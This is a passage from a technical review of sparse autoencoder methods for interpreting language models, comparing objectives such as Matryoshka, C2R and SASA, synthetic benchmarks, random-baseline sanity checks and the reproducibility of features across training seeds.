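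Jin and colleagues compared the methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The table gives averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption. The overlap score is the average similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour's. The output score is 1 if replacing activations with reconstructions leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, and 0 if it does as much damage as setting the activations to zero.

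| Method | Absorption rate | Overlap | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.099 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.960 |

Jin and colleagues write that C2R consistently had the least absorption in this test, but Matryoshka's rate was lower in their results. Matryoshka also had a lower rate than C2R in four of their five other comparisons, which varied the model, layer or training data. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where even BatchTopK had an absorption rate below 1%, so there was little left to improve. Matryoshka also lost little reconstruction quality, and on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B it tied with C2R for the best output score.

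C2R's advantage over OrtSAE is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. C2R had less absorption in every comparison, and adding it to OrtSAE reduced the absorption rate from 0.061 to 0.052 in a single run. The batch term therefore probably helps a little, but most of the improvement over BatchTopK seems to come from separating similar directions, which both C2R and OrtSAE do. Without the similarity weight, C2R still had low absorption, but its output score fell to 0.84.

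The overlap scores are weak evidence that OrtSAE and C2R find better features, because both methods train directly against overlap. If two true features have similar directions, the penalty could push their latents away from those directions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Two tests of targeted edits ablate the latents for one concept and check the effect on classifiers. Matryoshka did best on these tests, and C2R did better than OrtSAE. About 4.6% of OrtSAE's latents never fired, compared with 0.9% for C2R and about 0.1% for the others.

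Choosing a better L0 can also remove much of the absorption without changing the training objective. Jin and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.19 for BatchTopK at an L0 of 100, while Bussmann and colleagues reported 0.49 at an L0 of 40. The two experiments used different text, but Jin and colleagues found 0.19 again when they trained on the same collection as Bussmann and colleagues.

### Features that need several dimensions

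All of these methods give each latent one direction, but some clusters of similar latents may be pieces of a feature that no single direction can represent. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week as points around a circle, in order. They also found circles for months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in the larger Mistral 7B. Each representation is still linear in the sense that the circle lies in a plane and adds to the rest of the activation, but it has two coordinates instead of one.

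A plane of activations may contain two separate one-dimensional features instead of a single two-dimensional one, so Engels and colleagues define when a two-dimensional feature is irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as the directions for different dog breeds might be. A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates are not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and most of its points have both coordinates nonzero along any pair of axes.

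To find such features, the researchers grouped an SAE's latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and looked for irreducible shapes. The search depends on SAEs breaking a circle into many latents, which they do because of the sparsity rule. Two perpendicular axes can describe any point on the circle, but most points then need two active latents. A dictionary with a latent for each short arc needs only one active latent per point.

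If points are spread evenly around a circle and only one latent can fire at a time, 4 evenly spaced directions give an average squared error of 18% of the activation's squared length. The error falls to 5% with 8 directions and 0.6% with 24. If the feature has only seven values, such as the days of the week, one latent per day is enough. These latents would be easy to interpret, but a list of them would not show that the model arranges the days in a circle. Engels and colleagues report evidence from intervention experiments that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to do arithmetic with days and months, so the arrangement matters for explaining the computation.

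### How many directions a feature needs

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) turns this argument into a general criterion. For a feature whose values have length t and lie in a d-dimensional subspace, the k-sparse covering number N is the smallest number of directions for which every value is within a distance ε of some combination of at most k of them. Dalili and Mahdavi say the feature splits if N is greater than k.

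They assume that the feature's values fill at least a small patch of the sphere of radius t. If k is less than d, then for small enough errors

N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C depends on d, k and the size of the patch, but not on ε. The exponent comes from a counting argument. There are fewer than Nᵏ ways to choose k directions from N. The combinations of k directions fill a k-dimensional slice of the subspace, and the values within ε of that slice take up roughly a share (ε/t)^(d − k) of the sphere. The slices can cover the patch only if Nᵏ times this share is at least some constant, which rearranges to the formula.

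For a six-dimensional feature and k = 1, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 32. With k = 3, the bound only doubles. With k = 6, six perpendicular directions reconstruct every value exactly, so the feature does not need to be split. An SAE may need twelve latents, because its activations cannot be negative and each direction and its opposite therefore need separate latents.

An SAE must therefore split a feature if the error has to be small and fewer latents can fire for the feature than it has dimensions. But an SAE with an L0 of 100 can easily use two latents for a circle. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to inputs with several features, but only when the limit on the total number of active latents is below the dimension of the one feature. This is unlikely for a circle in a realistic SAE, because a circle has only two dimensions.

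Their experiment with artificial features suggests that competition between features can have a similar effect at less extreme limits. They counted how many latents of a TopK SAE accounted for 90% of each feature's reconstruction. With an L0 of 64, the count was about 32 for 16-dimensional features and 8 for four-dimensional ones, or two per dimension. When they reduced L0 to 32, reconstruction got worse and the count for the 16-dimensional features rose to 647, while the count for the four-dimensional features stayed near 8.

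The L1 penalty encourages splitting even without a limit on active latents. A point of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular axes has an L1 penalty of about 1.41 if the SAE uses both axes, but 1 if it has a latent for the diagonal. Averaged around the circle, the penalty for exact reconstruction is 1.27 with 4 directions, 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the L1 loss. Their proof, which does not cover TopK, assumes that the penalty is not too strong and that each input gets its best possible code.

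### Manifolds and the growth of dictionaries

If a common feature can absorb latents indefinitely, a wider dictionary may not contain many more features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, study this as a problem of allocating latents. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a continuous shape, such as a circle or sphere. Let pᵢ be how often feature i occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) the loss on it when the SAE gives it nᵢ latents. The SAE then minimises

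p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

with the total number of latents fixed at N. If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, the best dictionary has one latent for each of the N most common features. If every feature is a manifold, each additional latent can lower its loss slightly, and a common manifold may be worth more latents than a rare feature that has none.

Suppose pᵢ is proportional to i^−(1+α) and the loss on each feature is proportional to n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of latents that represent new features shrinks towards zero as N grows. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others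 were single directions, and there a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling slowly up to at least 10,000 latents, with β at about 0.05. When the length of the activations also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. They consider varying lengths more realistic and think this result is probably the strongest argument against this happening in practice.

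The encoder probably explains why this seems to contradict Dalili and Mahdavi's result. A new direction reduces the L1 penalty by the same proportion at every length, but a latent can be limited to a short arc only by a threshold that the activation must exceed. A fixed threshold makes the arc narrow for weak activations and wide for strong ones, so no single threshold works at every length. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof assumes the best code for each input, which an SAE's encoder may be unable to compute.

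The evidence from real models is mixed. Dense tiling should produce many latents with almost identical directions. Michaud and colleagues found few of these in Gemma Scope SAEs, and when they examined one SAE, one latent in each near-identical pair never fired. An SAE trained on an image model had many more, but they could have been duplicates. The circles that Engels and colleagues found show that some features spread over several latents, but not that these features take up most of a large dictionary.

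### Learning groups of directions

Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy is to apply sparsity to groups of latents. Their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) divides the latents into K groups of r. The encoder computes a vector of r numbers for each group, and only the s groups whose vectors have the largest norms stay active. The decoder then uses all r numbers from each active group, including any negative ones. Using two coordinates of a group counts the same toward the limit of s as using one, so there is no reason to split a circle into arcs.

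Features do not all have r dimensions, so the loss includes another penalty. For each group, this penalty is the sum of the singular values of the matrix that maps an activation to that group's part of the reconstruction. The singular values measure how strongly the group uses each dimension, so the penalty encourages groups to drop dimensions they do not need. In a test with known features, it reduced the effective dimension of groups for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above the correct value of 1. Groups for eight-dimensional features kept an effective dimension of 7.9.

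The researchers prove that if a single feature's values cover a whole sphere evenly and one group can fire, the best solution uses one group for the entire feature. The proof requires r to be at least the feature's dimension and the penalty to be small enough. The proof doesn't cover inputs with several features, where the encoder must also select the right groups.

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small with 4,096 groups of 6 latents, with 20 groups active at a time. They compared it with SAEs with the same number of decoder directions and an L0 of 120. In the first-letter test, a letter's main latents all failed in 8.7% of cases for SASA and 21.4% for BatchTopK, the best of the other methods. They also tested ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours, by trying to predict which member of a family was present from one SASA group or up to six ordinary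 latents. Accuracy was 86.2% for SASA and 68.9% for BatchTopK.

SASA's reconstructions were less accurate, preserving 98.7% of the layer's benefit to GPT-2's predictions, compared with 99.6% or more for the other methods. SASA also scored lower on a test of how well a written description predicts when a unit fires, at 83.2% compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for the others.

Part of the difference between SASA and the ordinary SAEs could come from training, because the ordinary SAEs trained on unnormalised activations and without SASA's gradual increase in learning rate. Matryoshka also failed to beat BatchTopK in the first-letter test, which conflicts with both sets of results on Gemma-2-2B. Either its advantage does not extend to GPT-2 or this version was poorly tuned. In the family tests, the researchers selected latents for detecting the family as a whole, which favours a group that holds all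 the family's members. The first-letter test is the fairer comparison because it scored individual latents for every method.

Larger groups reduce absorption mainly for families of related values. Using groups of two instead of six raised average absorption in the family tests from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to Matryoshka's 46.4%, but raised it only from 11.3% to 13.9% in the first-letter test.

The best evidence that a model uses a group's subspace comes from Mistral 7B, where one SASA group contained all twelve months in a ring. Removing that group's component from the activation reduced the probability that the next token was a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing control subspaces left it at 84.7% or more. In other prompts, adding a vector from the group raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%. Results for weekdays were similar. These edits show that the subspace affects whether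 the model produces a month, but not that the model uses the order of the months around the ring.

A group can also combine separate features. In GPT-2, one SASA group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its subspace. If these categories never occur on the same token, the group may be reducible by Engels and colleagues' definition. Rotating a group's coordinates changes neither the reconstruction nor which groups fire, so the group has no natural axes, and the problem of rotated factors remains even within a correctly recovered subspace.

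### Matching the objective to the structure

A cluster of similar latents can have different causes. Reconstructing activations from the cluster alone and plotting them can help tell these causes apart. If the activations form a ring or another continuous shape, the cluster may represent one feature with several dimensions. If the latents share one direction and each adds a separate detail, a lost parent feature is more likely. Latents that respond to the same inputs may be duplicates. A tight L0 limit can produce all three patterns, so it makes sense to try a higher L0 first.

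| Suspected structure | Objective | What improves | What it costs | Signs of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate one-dimensional features | Ordinary SAE with a suitable L0 | Reconstruction, with the simplest training | No protection for parent features | General latents miss particular children, or clusters of latents trace a continuous shape |
| Parents and children | Matryoshka | General latents keep firing when specific ones do | Slightly worse reconstruction, longer training and hedging in the inner dictionaries | General latents contain parts of their children, or absorption continues within one nested level |
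| One feature spread over similar latents | C2R or OrtSAE | Less overlap and absorption, with little change in reconstruction | Possible distortion of features with similar directions, and more dead latents | Labelled probes for two features point in similar directions, but their latents do not |
| Features with several dimensions | SASA | One group can hold all the values of a feature | Worse reconstruction, less predictable units and no natural axes within a group | A group contains features that never occur together, or uses several dimensions for a one-dimensional feature |

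## Testing methods on known features and against random baselines

Explained variance, the most common score for comparing these objectives, is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Different dictionaries can reconstruct the same data equally well, as in the animal example, and when L0 is limited, a wrong dictionary can reconstruct it better than the correct one. An SAE can also explain most of the variance with common features alone and miss thousands of rare ones.

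To test recovery directly, researchers build activations from features they choose. They pick a direction for each feature, decide which features are active in each sample and how strongly, and add up the scaled directions. They train an SAE on the sums alone, then compare its latents with the features.

### SynthSAEBench

Earlier tests of this kind often used fewer than ten independent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to be larger and more realistic, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It generates each activation in four steps:

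1. Draw one number per feature from a normal distribution, with weak correlations between the numbers. A feature is on if its number exceeds a threshold, which sets how often the feature occurs.
2. Switch off every feature whose parent is off. If several children of one parent are on, keep one at random.
3. Draw a strength for each remaining feature, and scale each child's strength by its parent's.
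4. Multiply each direction by its strength and add the results, along with a fixed offset.

The most common feature has a base frequency of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. The hierarchy has 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. Each tree therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, for a total of 10,880. The other 5,504 features have no parent or child. On average, 34 features are active at once. A typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that packing a billion features into a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would produce similar overlap.

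The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are probably also too narrow. The benchmark scores directions with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs latents and features one to one. A random direction already has a similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest feature, so an MCC near that level means almost no recovery. For precision and recall, the benchmark compares each latent's firing with that of its nearest feature. The F1 score combines the two:

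F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Several latents can have the same nearest feature, so many copies of a few easy features could produce a high average F1. A low uniqueness score reveals such copies.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, but their F1 never exceeded about 0.88 at any L0. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally well. As in the first-letter experiments, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, since latents that fire more often detect more occurrences of a feature but also produce more false positives.

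The activations contained enough information for a much better score. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features, had an average F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. Some of this advantage probably comes from tuning a threshold for each probe, whereas a latent counts as firing at any value above zero. The gap cannot come from concepts that the activations do not represent, because every label here corresponds to one true direction.

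Changing the data made the scores diverge further. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance for most SAEs but slightly lowered F1. More variation in how strongly features activated raised MCC but lowered F1 for every type of SAE, because weak activations became hard to tell from the overlap of other features. The rise in MCC fits Peng and colleagues' theory that varying strengths help distinguish a feature from a fixed combination of features.

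### Matching Pursuit SAEs

An ordinary SAE chooses all its active latents at once from the original activation. A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and chooses them one at a time. It keeps track of a residual, the part of the activation not yet explained, which at first is the whole activation. Each round has three steps:

1. Take the dot product of the residual with every decoder direction, and select the latent with the largest.
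2. Add that dot product to the latent's activation.
3. Multiply the latent's direction by the dot product and subtract the result from the residual.

After k rounds, the residual is the reconstruction error. Decoder directions have length 1, so each subtraction leaves the residual perpendicular to the direction just used.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* introduced the Matching Pursuit SAE partly for parent and child features. Removing the parent's direction from the residual makes the child easier to find. In the paper's test on a small artificial tree, Matching Pursuit preserved the relationships within and between levels better than other SAEs. More rounds never increase the error, so a user can also change k after training.

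On SynthSAEBench, however, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1 scores. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three features have directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (0.8, 0.6), and only features 1 and 2 are active, each at strength 1. The activation is (1, 1), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, 1 and 1.4. The first round therefore selects feature 3, which is inactive. This leaves a residual of (−0.12, 0.16), so the second round selects feature 2 at a strength of 0.16. The reconstruction captures over 99% of the squared length, but it includes feature 3 wrongly, misses feature 1 and greatly underestimates feature 2.

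A TopK SAE could also select feature 3 by mistake, but it could not choose its other latents to correct the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the role of overlap by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, and therefore more overlap, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. Explained variance fell for every other type of SAE. This is good evidence that Matching Pursuit uses accidental overlaps to improve its reconstructions.

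The result complicates O'Neill and colleagues' argument for more powerful encoders. A better search can reduce the amortisation gap and still cause training to learn worse directions, particularly when most features have no latent of their own. A deeper hierarchy did not help Matching Pursuit either. With six levels below each root, Matryoshka still had the best MCC and F1. Matching Pursuit's one clear advantage was that none of its latents died in any setting.

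### A test that most SAEs failed

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found much worse recovery on simpler data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made the features independent, with an average of 20 active at once. Their SAEs had the correct width (3,200) and L0 (20).

In the first setting, every feature was active on 0.625% of samples. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this.

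In the second setting, frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3%. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. These recovery rates count every feature equally, but at these frequencies the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. Reconstruction can therefore be fairly good even when few features are recovered, but low recovery is a serious problem for anyone looking for a rare feature.

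### Why the two synthetic tests disagree

Overlap is a much bigger problem in Korznikov and colleagues' smaller test than in SynthSAEBench. In m dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/√m. If k features are active at similar strengths, their overlaps create an error of about √(k/m) when reading any other feature. This error is √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 of a feature's strength in the smaller test, but only √(34/768) ≈ 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. If the errors are normally distributed, about 40 absent features would look at least as strong as a typical active one in the smaller test, and almost none would in SynthSAEBench. An encoder can learn to correct some of these errors, but it has far more to correct in the smaller test.

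Rare features also affect the results more in the smaller test. About half of the features in its second setting are rarer than any in SynthSAEBench. MCC on SynthSAEBench averages over 4,096 matched pairs, so missing the other 12,288 features does not lower an SAE's score.

Differences in the data cannot fully explain the conflicting results, though. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench, the results still differed from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. The table gives the average highest cosine similarity between true and learned features at two values of k, the target L0.

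| SAE | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka came last here, although it had the best MCC in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. The two scores match features differently, so they are not directly comparable, but that alone is unlikely to reverse the ranking. Differences in training settings probably matter too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data and gave Matryoshka an extra loss to revive dead latents at each nested level, while Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own test. One poor result is therefore weak evidence against a whole type of SAE. TopK's success does not contradict the SynthSAEBench paper, which did not test TopK.

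### How far synthetic results carry over

Real features may not be single directions, so the reasons an SAE succeeds or fails on synthetic data may not apply to a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a lower bound. SAEs assume linear features, so a method that fails on data built to satisfy that assumption is unlikely to work where the assumption may be false.

The reply is convincing for ordinary SAEs if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other ways, but Korznikov and colleagues' data may be harder. If 200 to 250 features are active in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated in their work on L0, the same calculation gives an overlap error of about 0.3, which is between the values for the two synthetic tests. The reply is also weaker for methods designed for other structures. A method that learns groups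 of directions has no advantage on data without multi-dimensional features, so a low score would not show that it fails on circles.

Passing a test on synthetic data is weaker evidence than failing one, because nobody knows how many features the data should have or how much they should correlate and overlap. SynthSAEBench reproduces some patterns seen in language models, where Matryoshka SAEs score well despite poor reconstruction and Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly. But the evidence for those patterns in language models comes partly from SAEBench, whose tests also have problems.

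### Noise in SAEBench

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for SAEs on language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six of its tests. Two use sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few latents. The original version has 5 data sets, and a newer one, sae-probes, has 113. Another test, automated interpretability, measures how well a written description of a latent predicts when the latent fires. A fourth, RAVEL, edits one property of a subject, such as the country of a city, and checks whether other properties stay the same.

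The remaining two tests delete latents and measure the effect on classifiers. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether deleting latents for one class harms that class's classifier more than the others.

Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is significant at the 95% level, which is about 3.93 times the standard deviation.

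| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also ran versions of the probing and deletion tests on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. Single-feature probing with four latents had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MCC, while TPP with 10 latents had a correlation of −0.03. SCR with 10 latents had a correlation of 0.65, but a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so SAEs with higher MCC tended to score worse.

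On Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents fell as training progressed, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests. Some of the evidence for Matryoshka and C2R in the previous section came from tests of this kind, so that evidence deserves less weight.

Sparse probing is more reliable but can fail to distinguish between SAEs. On the synthetic data, nearly all trained SAEs reached an accuracy above 0.99 when the classifier could use 16 latents, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Small design changes were also hard to detect on Gemma. When Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The check against MCC depends on SynthSAEBench's assumptions, and it could not cover RAVEL or automated interpretability,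 which need real language.

### Supervised probes on real models

Even a reliable ranking of SAEs does not show that the best one is useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAEs with ordinary classifiers on 113 tasks, such as detecting front-page headlines or logical entailment. It mainly used Gemma-2-9B and took the activation at the last token of each text.

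Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the k latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, with k set to 16 or 128. The competing methods included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks, all applied directly to the model's activations. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

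Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would favour SAEs by luck. The researchers therefore chose the best method for each task on validation data and then measured it on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

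Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a small set of meaningful latents might prevent overfitting. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples and made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, but SAE probes gave no improvement on average. In a direct comparison, ordinary logistic regression did better when labels were incorrect or the type of text shifted.

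These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs as a general replacement for probes. They are less direct evidence about feature recovery, because a label such as "front-page headline" may combine many features, and an SAE could represent each one correctly and still make a poor classifier. SynthSAEBench removes that ambiguity by using single features as labels, and probes did better there too. But probes need labels, so they cannot replace SAEs for finding features nobody has thought to look for.

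### Random baselines

A high score on a real model means little without knowing what an SAE would score if it had learned nothing useful. In the second part of their study, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting what an SAE could learn:

- In a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
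- In a frozen encoder, the encoder directions are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table compares these baselines with a fully trained BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All four have 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, and the scores are averages over three seeds. The frozen decoder's random directions follow the covariance of real activations, which improved its reconstruction.

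| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder also scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, so the usual scores cannot be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The scores are at least too close for a high value to be convincing by itself. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

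No single baseline does well on everything, so "match" is too strong. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on RAVEL. In all 30 comparisons across three model layers, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance. They also scored significantly higher on single-latent probing in 21 of the comparisons and on RAVEL in 20. With only three seeds, the remaining cases do not show that the methods are equal.

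The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point is 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction. Training can therefore give a latent a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95 lowers the possible similarity with a true feature to about 0.31, but the RAVEL score fell only to 0.681 and single-latent probing to 0.637. RAVEL therefore does not seem to require accurate directions.

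Both decoder baselines learn which inputs make their latents fire, and the probing and interpretability tests depend only on that. The frozen-encoder baseline is therefore a fairer control for those tests. It did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

RAVEL scores should also be compared with the score of an edit that does nothing. That score should be about 0.5, because RAVEL averages whether the intended property changed and whether other properties stayed the same. One failed baseline for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored only 0.512. The baselines scored about the same, which mostly shows that neither they nor the trained SAE produced useful edits.

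Frozen versions of TopK also scored competitively on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK succeeded on synthetic data only because the setting was simple. But if these scores cannot distinguish good features from random ones, they cannot show that TopK failed to find good features.

Another control is to randomise the language model instead of the SAE. This tests whether latents reflect what the model learned, whereas a frozen SAE tests whether a score depends on what the SAE learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, extended Bricken and colleagues' early experiment with shuffled weights. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*,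 a later version of the paper, reports similar scores for trained and random transformers in many settings across a wide range of model sizes.

### A minimum protocol

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new type of SAE. Combined with the synthetic tests and Chanin's controls, this suggests the following minimum:

1. Train the SAE on synthetic data with overlap, correlation, hierarchy and unequal frequencies. Try several L0 values and include a width below the number of features.
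2. Report MCC, uniqueness, precision and recall alongside explained variance, and show recovery separately for common and rare features.
3. Run each test on a perfect dictionary and on random ones. Discard any test that ranks the perfect dictionary below trained SAEs.
4. Train labelled probes on the same activations to measure how much information the SAE's latents miss.
5. On a real model, train the three frozen baselines with the same data and settings as the SAE. For claims about what the model learned, also train an SAE on a randomised copy of the model.
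6. Repeat both training and evaluation with several seeds, and ignore differences smaller than the noise.
7. Compare the SAE with the best baseline on each score separately, and state what score an SAE would get by doing nothing.

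## Checking that features recur when training is repeated

Researchers can also check an SAE without labels or synthetic data. They train it twice on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights, and see whether the same latents appear. If the activations determine a unique dictionary and training finds it, both runs should produce it.

### Matching latents between runs

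Latents have no fixed order, so researchers have to match them before comparing runs. They usually pair latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm and count the pairs whose cosine similarity is above a threshold, often 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees). A simpler method is to match each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other run, allowing repeats.

A small example shows how much these choices can matter. Let p, c, q, h and g be mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1. The table gives the cosine similarity between each of the three directions run A learns (rows) and each of the three run B learns (columns).

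| | p | (q + h)/√2 | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8p + 0.6c | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the nearest-neighbour rule finds a match for all three latents in run A, because two of them can match p. One-to-one matching finds only two, because it has to pair 0.8p + 0.6c with g. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the nearest-neighbour count to two and the one-to-one count to one, and at 0.9 both rules find a single match. Starting the comparison from run B instead of run A also lowers the nearest-neighbour count at 0.7 from three to two.

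A third option is to average the similarities of the one-to-one pairs, which gives 0.57 here. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. It is the MCC from the synthetic tests, applied to two learned dictionaries. An average may not show whether a few latents match perfectly or many match loosely, so it helps to also report how many pairs exceed given similarity levels. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, reports the share of matches above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

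### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a middle layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. A latent counted as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for an SAE with about 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B. Replacing one-to-one matching with the nearest-neighbour rule made almost no difference.

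Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted well when it fired, but its similarity to its counterpart in the other run was only 0.10. A single run therefore probably misses some interpretable latents.

The overlap fell as the SAEs became wider or used more active latents, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. These results help explain why Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents, since their SAEs were narrower and did not use TopK.

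Song and colleagues report better agreement. Their TopK SAEs, with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, had a PW-MCC of 0.80, and about 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. The most common latents had an average similarity of 0.96 across runs, compared with 0.51 for the rarest. Latents with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of paired latents' written descriptions from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.3 for the pairs with the most similar directions and 1.7 for those with the least similar.

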